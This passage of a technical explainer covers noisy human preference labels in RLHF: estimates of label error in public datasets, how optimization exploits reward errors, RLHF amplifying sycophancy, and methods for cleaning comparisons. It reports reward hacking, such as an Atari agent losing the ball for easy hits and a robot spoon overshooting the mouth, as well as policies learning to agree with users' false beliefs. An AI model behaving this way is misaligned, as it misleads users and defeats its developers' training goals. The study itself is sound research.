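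This is plausibly because length differs in almost every pair, while subtler qualities matter in only a few. Suppose annotators favour some feature 60% of the time. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the recorded share falls to 54%. Across 10,000 pairs, 54% is still easy to distinguish from 50%, because the standard error is half a point. Across 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 points, so the two can't be reliably distinguished.

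With 50% of the labels flipped, Wu reports a rank correlation of 0.39 between reward and length, which isn't comparable with the other figures. The ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 because the rewards were all close to zero. It is still odd that a model trained on random labels ranks responses by length at all.

When each label is equally likely to be right or flipped, any consistent preference for longer responses must come from the starting model or the training procedure, not the labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses a symmetry argument that applies here. Any set of such labels is as likely as its exact opposite, which would train the model in the opposite direction. Flipping labels may therefore reveal a bias that good labels would have corrected.

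### How noisy the public datasets are

These experiments add a known amount of noise, but nobody knows how much the datasets already contained. Published estimates vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that contradict a classifier's predictions. Other researchers have counted how often a reward model prefers the rejected response. The table includes HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit users' votes on replies.

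| Dataset | Flagged using Cleanlab | Reward model prefers the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 48% | n/a |
| HH-RLHF | 39% | about 25% |
| UltraFeedback | 6% | 20–30% |
| HelpSteer | 4% | 20–30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% | n/a |

By the Cleanlab figures, UltraFeedback is more than six times cleaner than HH-RLHF. By the reward-model figures, the two are about equally noisy.

The main reason is that Pan and colleagues' method scores single responses, not pairs. According to the paper's appendix, for UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF they took one existing score for each response, such as its helpfulness, and labelled the response positive if the score was above the median. The low percentages therefore mean that these scores were fairly predictable from the text, but they don't show how often the better response in a pair has the "chosen" label.

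Pan and colleagues don't explain in their appendix how responses in HH-RLHF and SHP got their labels. But they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they probably split each pair and labelled the chosen response positive and the rejected one negative.

That would produce many false alarms. Suppose one prompt has responses with rewards of 2 and 1, another has responses with rewards of −1 and −2, and annotators choose the better response both times. A classifier that scores one response at a time, with a cut-off of zero, would classify the first pair as good and the second pair as bad. It would contradict the labels on two of the four responses, although both preferences are correct. The 39% and 48% are therefore poor estimates of how many preference labels are wrong.

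Counting how often a reward model disagrees with the labels at least compares the two responses to the same prompt. The 25% for HH-RLHF comes from Wang and colleagues' ten models. *RLTHF* (2025) reports the same percentage for HH-RLHF and 20% for TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues found that an outside reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two other datasets.

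When the reward model disagrees with a label, the reward model may be wrong. Suppose 16% of labels are wrong, the reward model picks the wrong response on 20% of pairs, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The reward model and the label will then disagree on about 30% of pairs, and the label will be right in 57% of those cases.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check some of the disagreements. Among the 500 validation pairs with the most negative gaps, GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the original labels. It agreed with 54% where the gap was near zero and 96% where the gap was most positive. This suggests that most labels at the negative extreme are wrong, while most of those near zero are close to random. However, GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses, that leads both to reject a correct label.

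*RLTHF* offers some further evidence. Flipping the labels that conflicted with its model's predictions produced a better DPO policy on both datasets, so the flips probably corrected more labels than they made wrong. Together these results suggest that a substantial minority of labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, but they don't support a precise figure.

### Which errors more data can fix

Random flips are the easiest kind of error to overcome with more labels. At a flip rate of e, it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to tell which response in a close pair is better. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Extra labels make estimates of the shrunken gaps more precise, but they don't restore the gaps' original size. That requires an estimate of the flip rate, which some training methods use to correct the loss.

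Some errors that look one-sided also amount to random label flips. *ROPO* (2024) points out that the order of two responses is arbitrary, and swapping them swaps the correct label. If an annotator clicks the left-hand response too often but the software places responses at random, the extra clicks favour good and bad responses equally.

Instance-dependent noise, where the flip rate varies between pairs, is harder to fix. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models it as a flip after the annotator's judgment, with a probability that depends on the content of the pair. Suppose the flip rate is 10% on ordinary pairs, which make up 80% of the data, and 60% on technical ones, where most annotators miss fluently written mistakes. The average is 20%, the same as in the first example. If careful experts would prefer the better response 90% of the time, the recorded labels would favor it 82% of the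 time on ordinary pairs and 42% on technical ones. More labels would make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer on technical questions, and this problem would not be visible in the average flip rate.

If the flip rate stays below 50% on every pair, collecting more labels can still show which response is better. But the relative sizes of the learned reward gaps between responses will be wrong, because the gaps shrink more on pairs with more labeling errors.

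Systematic errors favour a feature of the response, such as its length or format, and more labels can't cancel them out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found surface features over-represented among the chosen responses in a dataset used to train four reward models, and the models relied on those features too much. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), researchers had GPT-4o rewrite good and bad answers in different formats, so that format alone revealed the label. All the models then reached over 99% accuracy on the altered training data. A model could also reach that accuracy by memorizing the data, but the format would be much easier to learn.

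*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared random and systematic errors in the ratings used to train a model that combines several AI judges' scores. The model still explained over half of the variation in preference scores when 30% of the training ratings had random noise. It explained less than 40% when half of the ratings were consistently too high or too low, or squeezed into a narrower range. This comparison is rough because the share of corrupted ratings differed. Also, if an annotator rates everything two points too high, the error cancels in a pairwise comparison and does no harm.

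More data can fail to help even when the errors don't favour any feature. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), adding more preferences with noisy labels seemed to make the results worse in a simulated task where a robot feeds a person. In the situations covered by the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from clean labels, but it was further away in the situations the robot met during reinforcement learning. Extra labels are therefore most useful when they cover the kinds of response the policy will produce.

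Systematic errors can also come from software. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Collecting more ratings with the same code would have repeated the error.

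## How faults in the data reach the policy

A reward model can score most responses correctly and still train a bad policy. Test pairs are a sample of ordinary responses, but optimization pushes the policy toward the responses with the highest rewards, and the reward model overrates some of these.

### How optimization finds errors

The effect is simplest to see in best-of-N sampling. Suppose the quality of a model's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors follow an independent bell curve of the same width. The highest-scoring of 64 responses will score about 3.3 above average, with half of that coming from quality and half from error.

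Errors like these halve the apparent gain, but quality still rises with N. It can fall if some responses are both bad and hugely overrated. Suppose one response in 1,000 is terrible but gets an extremely high reward. A test set would rarely contain such a response, but best-of-64 would select one on 6% of prompts and best-of-1,000 on 63%.

Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes how often the policy writes each response. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of response once in a million attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 1.5 while scoring everything else equally. If the drift penalty β is 0.1, the fully trained policy will write that kind of response about three quarters of the time.

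In over-optimization, or reward hacking, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes an early case from video games. Annotators compared short clips of play, and in Pong and Breakout they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. As a result, the agent could sometimes increase its learned reward by losing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

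The best-known study of the effect in language models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton released in 2022 and published in 2023. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Gao and colleagues showed that optimizing against an imperfect reward can make a policy worse by the true standard, and derived scaling laws for the decline. Rafailov and colleagues later found similar over-optimization in methods like DPO, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model.

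*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also found that when a policy is trained on a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner than it does with the gold reward, and may fall if training continues long enough. Developers therefore usually stop after a few passes through the prompts. The paper's main new point is that, in a run that short, a reward model can also fail because the policy learns from it too slowly.

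### Best-of-N with flipped labels

Wu used best-of-N sampling to test whether flipped labels lead to worse responses. A small Google model generated 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Reward models trained with 0% to 50% of their labels flipped then selected the best of the first N candidates, with N doubling from 1 to 64, and a gold reward model scored the selected responses.

Selection raised the gold reward by 0.335 when no labels were flipped. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size gives the selected response a 58% chance of beating a random one. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was effectively zero at 50%.

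Each reward model's score for the response it chose kept rising with N, even for the model trained at a flip rate of 50%. This would happen with any scores that vary, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who tracks only the reward will therefore see it rise steadily whether or not the responses improve.

The gold reward model was trained on HH-RLHF with the labels unflipped. Its scores can reveal the damage from added flips, but they also reflect whatever errors the dataset already contained. The 0.335 is also too favorable, because Wu graded the model trained on unflipped labels with itself or, at best, with a near copy from another training run. The result at 50% is unsurprising, since labels flipped at that rate contain no information. The decline at lower flip rates is more useful evidence, although Wu didn't train a policy with reinforcement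 learning or test whether people would notice the difference.

A bias toward length is one fault that this gold model would partly miss, because its own rewards rise slightly with length. If rewards and lengths follow bell curves, the correlations given earlier (0.16 with no added flips and 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%) mean that best-of-64 selects responses about 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations longer than average, respectively. These figures are rough because Wu measured the correlation across different prompts, and it may be weaker among responses to the same prompt.

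### How a shared bias grows

Optimization can also magnify a bias that annotators share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses one such bias, a preference for responses that agree with the user. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

Training can amplify a slight bias in the preference data. Suppose that 55% of the time, annotators prefer a response that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. The reward gap between the two responses is then 0.2. If the starting model agrees with such mistakes 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the fully trained policy will agree 65% of the time. With β at 0.05, it will agree 93% of the time.

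Shapira and colleagues prove an exact condition for this drift. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here for the drift penalty, training changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. Agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones.

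When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, comparing the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses before training is enough to tell which kind will become more common. As β gets smaller, the highest rewards dominate, and the kind with the lower average can become more common instead. Suppose the starting model agrees half of the time and every agreeing response has a reward of 1. Of the correcting responses, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 5, for an average of 0.5. With β at 10, agreement rises slightly, to 51%. With β at 1, it falls to 15%. Agreement can also rise when agreeing responses have the lower average, if a few of them have very high rewards.

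The policy's behavior after training also depends on how the starting model behaved. If the average of exp(r/β) is twice as high for agreeing responses as for other responses, a model that agreed 50% of the time will agree 67% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2% of the time.

### From annotators' choices to a tilted reward

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds of annotators choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two correcting ones, don't affect this difference.

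Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer it, so agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower reward than correction. Suppose annotators prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time for 90% of agreeing responses, but only 1% of the time for the other 10%, which are dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

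Random label flips can undo this protection because they shrink large gaps most. At a flip rate of 20%, the strong rejections of dangerous responses lose most of their weight. In the example, the average log-odds rises to +0.08, so the reward is now higher for agreement. Flips unrelated to agreement can therefore make a policy more sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should be more common when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as in PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The paper offers this as a conjecture and doesn't test it. A direct test would have the prompt writers and a separate group label the same pairs of responses.

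### Agreement in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then looked for this tilt toward agreement in three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions with a misleading hint or a challenge added. In one, the user asks whether muscle becomes fat when people stop exercising, and guesses that it does. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

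Next, they applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different model. Selecting from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

Part of this result is built in, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses. But the test also shows that a tilt measured on responses written to instructions carries over to another model's ordinary responses. The tilt may not be entirely about agreement, because the two sets of instructions probably produced different styles and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth.

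On most prompts the reward was higher for responses that corrected the user, so these measurements alone don't show that training makes a policy more sycophantic overall. A policy trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the model it started from, but that comparison covers only one pair of models.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement from increasing. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages of exp(r/β). To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They didn't train a policy with the penalty.

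### More pairs or more relevant ones

Collecting more pairs helps less if they don't resemble the cases that matter. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from four datasets, and accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset generally improved. It improved most on PKU-SafeRLHF, by an average of 2.4–4.7% each time the data doubled, depending on the model.

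On RewardBench, whose prompts come from other sources, more data often left the score unchanged and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more. At every size tested, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. On safety, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

This doesn't mean that PKU-SafeRLHF has better labels, because its pairs are about safety and so suit that test. HH-RLHF also won on reasoning, even though a substantial minority of its labels are probably wrong. The researchers recommend that anyone who releases a dataset report how much better the full dataset performs than a random 10–25% of it.

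Good coverage of a test set can still leave gaps that a policy will find. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* trained rewards for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons, all labelled correctly by a program. The rewards predicted new preferences well, but most of the robots trained on them failed:

| Task | Accuracy on test preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
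|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the training data. The learned reward therefore increased as the spoon moved in that direction, and kept increasing after it passed the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

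In the feeding task mentioned earlier, noisy labels made this kind of failure worse and harder to detect, because the reward learned from them looked closer to the true reward than it was. On a scale where 0 means equivalent to the true reward, its distance was 0.136 in situations from the training data, compared with 0.165 for the reward learned from perfect labels. In situations that the robot reached during reinforcement learning, the distance was 0.164 with noisy labels and 0.130 with perfect ones. These differences are small and the figures average only three runs, but policy performance also fell sharply with noisy labels while accuracy on test preferences stayed high.

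Chatbot training differs in that the drift penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The researchers tried penalizing the robots for leaving the situations in the training data, but the robots exploited that penalty too and performed worse.

### Pairs from the current policy

One way to cover the responses a policy will produce is to keep labelling them as it trains. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 labels before the main training and 6,300 more during it. To test whether the timing mattered, they froze finished reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than the originals, and their actual score collapsed while their predicted reward rose.

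Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they trained new agents with frozen reward models. These models had learned from all 6,800 labels, but the labels covered the original agents' mistakes, and the new agents found different loopholes. When labelling continued during training, a loophole soon appeared in the clips, and annotators could mark it down. By comparison, wrong labels at the 5–10% rate observed in human annotators had little effect in most games, though they did considerable damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

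*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tested the same idea with a chatbot. For some prompts, the researchers used on-policy pairs, in which both responses came from the policy's starting model. For the rest, they used UltraFeedback's responses, which other models had written. The gold reward model labelled every pair.

| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Reward variance |
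|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

The model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses would have the highest accuracy on an ordinary held-out set, but it was the least accurate on the responses it had to score during the policy's training. A mixture seems safest, because using UltraFeedback's pairs for a quarter of the prompts lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by 0.4 percentage points and raised it on UltraFeedback's by 10 points. The policy's responses also change as it trains, so pairs collected at the start become less representative.

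### When accuracy predicts policy quality

Reward variance measures how much a reward model's scores vary across one policy's responses to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to 1/variance^(1/3), so this lower bound doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its original value.

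The researchers trained policies with the five reward models in the table and with a perfectly accurate one that they had altered to give nearly equal scores. They then correlated the reward models' properties with the rise in gold reward after one pass through the prompts. The correlation was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the responses in UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

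The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. There were only six reward models, and the altered one combined perfect accuracy with the lowest variance, which lowers both correlations. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the other five identically, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It better supports the warning against relying on accuracy measured on other models' responses.

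A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several small language models. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own reward. The gold reward didn't rise as much, because the model too often scored worse responses higher. No reward model was best for every policy, so a developer can't rely on a public ranking to choose one.

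Variance matters much less for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method, however close together its scores are. A developer using best-of-N can therefore rely more on accuracy, provided the test pairs come from the model that will write the candidates. A developer using reinforcement learning should also score several of the policy's responses to each prompt and check that the rewards differ enough to learn from.

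## Finding and removing bad comparisons

Developers can try to clean existing data automatically by using a detector to flag suspect pairs, then either removing those pairs or flipping their labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 combinations of a detector with removal or flipping in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Removing pairs usually worked better than flipping them, and the best method removed a pair when a majority of outside reward models scored the rejected response higher. The other methods lowered the policy's score more often than they raised it.

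### What each detector computes

The simplest way to find bad comparisons is to use an AI judge. Yeh and Li showed GPT-4o each prompt with its two responses in random order, had it score both from 1 to 10, and flagged the pair if the response the annotators had rejected got the higher score. At their prices, judging all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF would cost about $350. The flags reflect GPT-4o's preferences, which may differ from what the annotators were asked to look for. They also ran each pair in only one order, so some flags may depend on which response came first.

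Reward-gap filtering needs no outside judge. The developer trains several reward models on the dataset itself, each with a different random seed. For every pair, the developer subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's, averages this gap across the models, and flags the pairs with the lowest averages. Wang and colleagues scored pairs from HH-RLHF this way. In one pair, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the annotator chose a refusal over a response that gave one. The average gap was 9.16. In another, both responses ask what kind of running or program the user wants, and the average gap was 0.003.

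This method finds labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset, so it misses errors that most annotators share. If 60% of annotators prefer confident but false answers, the reward models learn to favour such answers, and the filter flags the labels of the 40% who chose correctly. The models have also been trained on the labels they are used to check, and may have memorized some of the wrong ones.

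Reward-model voting checks preference labels using reward models trained on other data. Yeh and Li chose six public models with high scores on RewardBench. A model's vote counts against a label if it scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The majority rule flags a pair if at least four votes go against its label, and the unanimous rule requires all six.

If each voter is wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of the others, the majority rule flags 90% of wrong labels and 2% of correct ones, while the unanimous rule flags only 26% of wrong labels and almost no correct ones. If all six voters instead make the same mistakes, both rules flag 80% of wrong labels and 20% of correct ones, which is no better than a single model. Three of the six voters use the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

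Two other detectors use only the prompt, not the responses or the label, so they remove wrong labels only by chance. A language model tags each prompt with its topics and tasks. The developer then keeps either the 6,000 prompts with the most tags or 6,000 prompts whose tags overlap as little as possible. Keeping only 6,000 pairs discards more than 96% of HH-RLHF.

The last group of detectors uses instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response:

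IFD = perplexity of the response given the prompt / perplexity of the response alone

Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less well. If a response has a perplexity of 20 on its own and 8 after the prompt, its IFD is 0.4. An IFD above 1 means that the prompt makes the response harder to predict, which suggests that the response doesn't answer the prompt.

One version removes pairs whose chosen response has an IFD above 1. It also removes the pairs whose chosen response has the lowest IFD, on the theory that they are too easy to teach the policy anything. Another version subtracts the rejected response's IFD from the chosen response's and flags the pairs with the lowest results. In those pairs, the prompt helps predict the chosen response more than it helps predict the rejected one. This is weak evidence that the label is wrong, because good answers are often predictable from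 the prompt.

### Influence functions

PrefCleanBench doesn't include influence functions, which estimate how each training pair affects the reward model's performance on a small set of trusted pairs:

influence = −∇L(trusted set)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(training pair)

Here ∇L and ∇ℓ are the gradients of the loss on the trusted set and on the training pair, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the loss on the trusted set, so the pair is suspect. For a language model, H is too large to invert exactly, so Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) approximated it and compressed the gradients in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. This let them process 100,000 pairs in about 11 hours.

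Tests of the method used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. One experiment flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer response, and another flipped 4.2% to favour the more sycophantic one. The trusted sets contained pairs with the opposite tendency, such as pairs whose chosen response was concise. The method's AUROC for finding the flipped labels, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other ways of ranking the pairs.

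Min and colleagues also ranked pairs with their original labels, using the trusted set of concise responses, and had people check the 100 most suspect ones. The checkers judged 47 labels wrong and 38 correct, and considered the other 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, only 13 labels were wrong. The method found errors at more than three times the rate of random sampling, but removing all the pairs it flagged would have discarded nearly as many correct labels as wrong ones.

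A trusted set of 50 pairs was enough in the experiments with flipped labels, but the pairs had to resemble the training data. When the trusted set came from HelpSteer2 instead, AUROC fell to 0.62.

The evidence that removing the flagged pairs improves a reward model is weaker. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. Removing the most harmful 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, but the test set had only 1,000 pairs, so the gain could easily be chance.

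Removing too many comparisons can also introduce bias. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used influence scores and similar methods to select from 155,577 Chatbot Arena votes. When it kept only a small share, the selected pairs favoured longer responses, and the reward model's loss on science, mathematics and coding pairs rose sharply.

Keeping every pair and learning a weight for each one worked better than selecting pairs. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model, calculated how changing each weight would affect the loss on a trusted set, adjusted the weights and repeated the process. The loss on test pairs was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best selection method. However, the trusted set had 6,796 pairs, which is a lot to verify. A low weight also doesn't mean that a label is wrong, since a correct vote about poetry may be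 irrelevant to a reward model for mathematics.

### The PrefCleanBench results

Yeh and Li applied each of the 13 methods to four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses in each cleaned dataset, then trained it further with DPO. A gold reward model that wasn't one of the voters scored the resulting policies:

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
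|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
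| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompts with most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompts with varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| IFD of chosen response, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Majority voting with removal had the highest gold reward on every dataset. Removal also beat flipping in 16 of the 20 cases where both used the same detector and dataset. But cleaning raised the gold reward in only 22 of 52 cases. On UltraFeedback, only three methods raised it, one by just 0.005.

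The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to explain. A majority also rejects any pair that all six voters reject, so the unanimous rule removes a subset of the pairs that the majority rule removes. Yet removing the smaller set nearly halved the gold reward, while removing the larger set raised it by a third. Results may vary a lot between training runs, but Yeh and Li give one figure per setting, without error bars.

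They suggest that voting works well partly because it removes pairs in which both responses are harmful. They argue that a single AI judge, which has to pick one of the two, keeps such a pair about half the time, while a committee gives mixed votes and is more likely to remove it. But if the voters are guessing, the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge, because their majority rule removes a pair only when at least four of the six votes go against its label, and random votes do that only 34% of the time.

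With Llama-3-8B, majority voting with removal also worked for most other training algorithms, raising the gold reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset, including those with DPO. The worst failure was on HelpSteer2 with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), where the gold reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

Changing the base model made more difference. With four other models, the method always raised the gold reward on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, so developers should test the method on their own model before relying on it.

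### Reasons for caution

The other measure in PrefCleanBench, the win–tie rate, makes cleaning look much better. It is the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o judged that the policy trained on cleaned data beat or tied the one trained on the original data. The rate was above 50% in 45 of the 52 cases. But two equally good policies that tie on 30% of prompts would each have a rate of 65%, so a rate above 50% isn't evidence of improvement. Even in the CPO failure, the rate was 70.5%.

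The gold reward could be biased towards voting in particular. Voting keeps the labels that match reward models' scores, which trains the policy to write responses that reward models score highly, and the gold model may share those models' biases. Yeh and Li repeated the evaluation with two other reward models, and majority voting with removal still did best in most cases. However, one of the two has the same developer and design as one of the voters. Even so, that model scored the policy trained without cleaning highest on UltraFeedback.

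Yeh and Li had people check responses to only 50 prompts, all from HH-RLHF. They found high agreement between people and GPT-4o, which supports using GPT-4o as the judge on that dataset but doesn't test whether the removed labels were wrong. They acknowledge that, without verified labels, they can't measure how many errors each detector missed or how many correct labels it flagged.

PrefCleanBench also has no control that removes the same number of pairs at random. On HH-RLHF, the two prompt filters, which don't use the labels, discarded over 96% of the data and raised the gold reward by more than 0.7. This gain could come from better prompts or from training on less data.

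Majority voting may also work partly by removing bad prompts. Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that it flagged and found that some of the labels were correct but many of the prompts were poor, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, selecting pairs by reward gap usually beat selecting them at random.

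All the algorithms in PrefCleanBench train a policy without a separate reward model, so the results may not carry over to reward models. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from reward models, which they trained on data with suspect labels corrected and then used for reinforcement learning without a drift penalty. The resulting policies drifted steadily, whereas the policy trained with an ordinary reward model drifted abruptly late in training. GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement on harmful prompts and a smaller one on ordinary requests.

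The ordinary reward model still did better on the original validation labels, but the corrected models performed more consistently on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. If the validation labels have the same errors as the training data, a developer who tests only on them could reject a helpful correction.

### How much to remove

Reward-gap filtering requires a cut-off, and Yeh and Li tried four:

| Share removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
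|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

The gold rewards only weakly support the conclusion that removing 20–30% of the data is best. On UltraFeedback, removing more data always made the result worse. On HelpSteer2, removing 10% lowered the gold reward by 0.85, while removing 20% raised it slightly. Swings like this probably reflect differences between training runs, and they are larger than many of the gains in the main table. The main table also reports each gap method at its best cut-off, chosen after seeing the results, so it overstates how well those methods would work in practice.

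A developer could instead check a sample of labels at several reward gaps and remove pairs only at gaps where at least half of the labels are wrong. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 rejected most labels with very negative gaps but only about half of those near zero, so the cut-off would be slightly below zero, whatever percentage of the data that removes.

### When flipping beats removal

Flipping a label has a larger effect than removing it, for better or worse. The table counts +1 when a pair teaches the reward model the right preference and −1 when it teaches the wrong one:

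| Flagged pair | Keep | Remove | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| The label is correct | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither response is better | False preference | 0 | False preference |

If one response is better in every flagged pair, flipping the labels is better than removing the pairs whenever more than half of the labels are wrong. GPT-4 disagreed with 84% of the HH-RLHF labels with the most negative gaps, so if GPT-4 is right, flipping them would produce 68 more correct labels than wrong ones per 100 pairs. For the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues had people check, the difference would be only 9, and the reward model would still learn a preference that doesn't exist from 15 ties.

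Removing flagged pairs is safer than flipping their labels when many of the pairs have no right answer. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) found six sources of unreliable labels in HH-RLHF, and only one was a plain mistake. In their example of a mistake, a user who likes board games asks for other date ideas, and the annotator chooses a response that talks only about board games. Flipping the label corrects that mistake, but it doesn't help when both responses are harmful or false, or when annotators have different tastes.

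*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also distinguishes correct labels, reversed labels and ties. It argues that removing reversed labels wastes data that could be useful once corrected.

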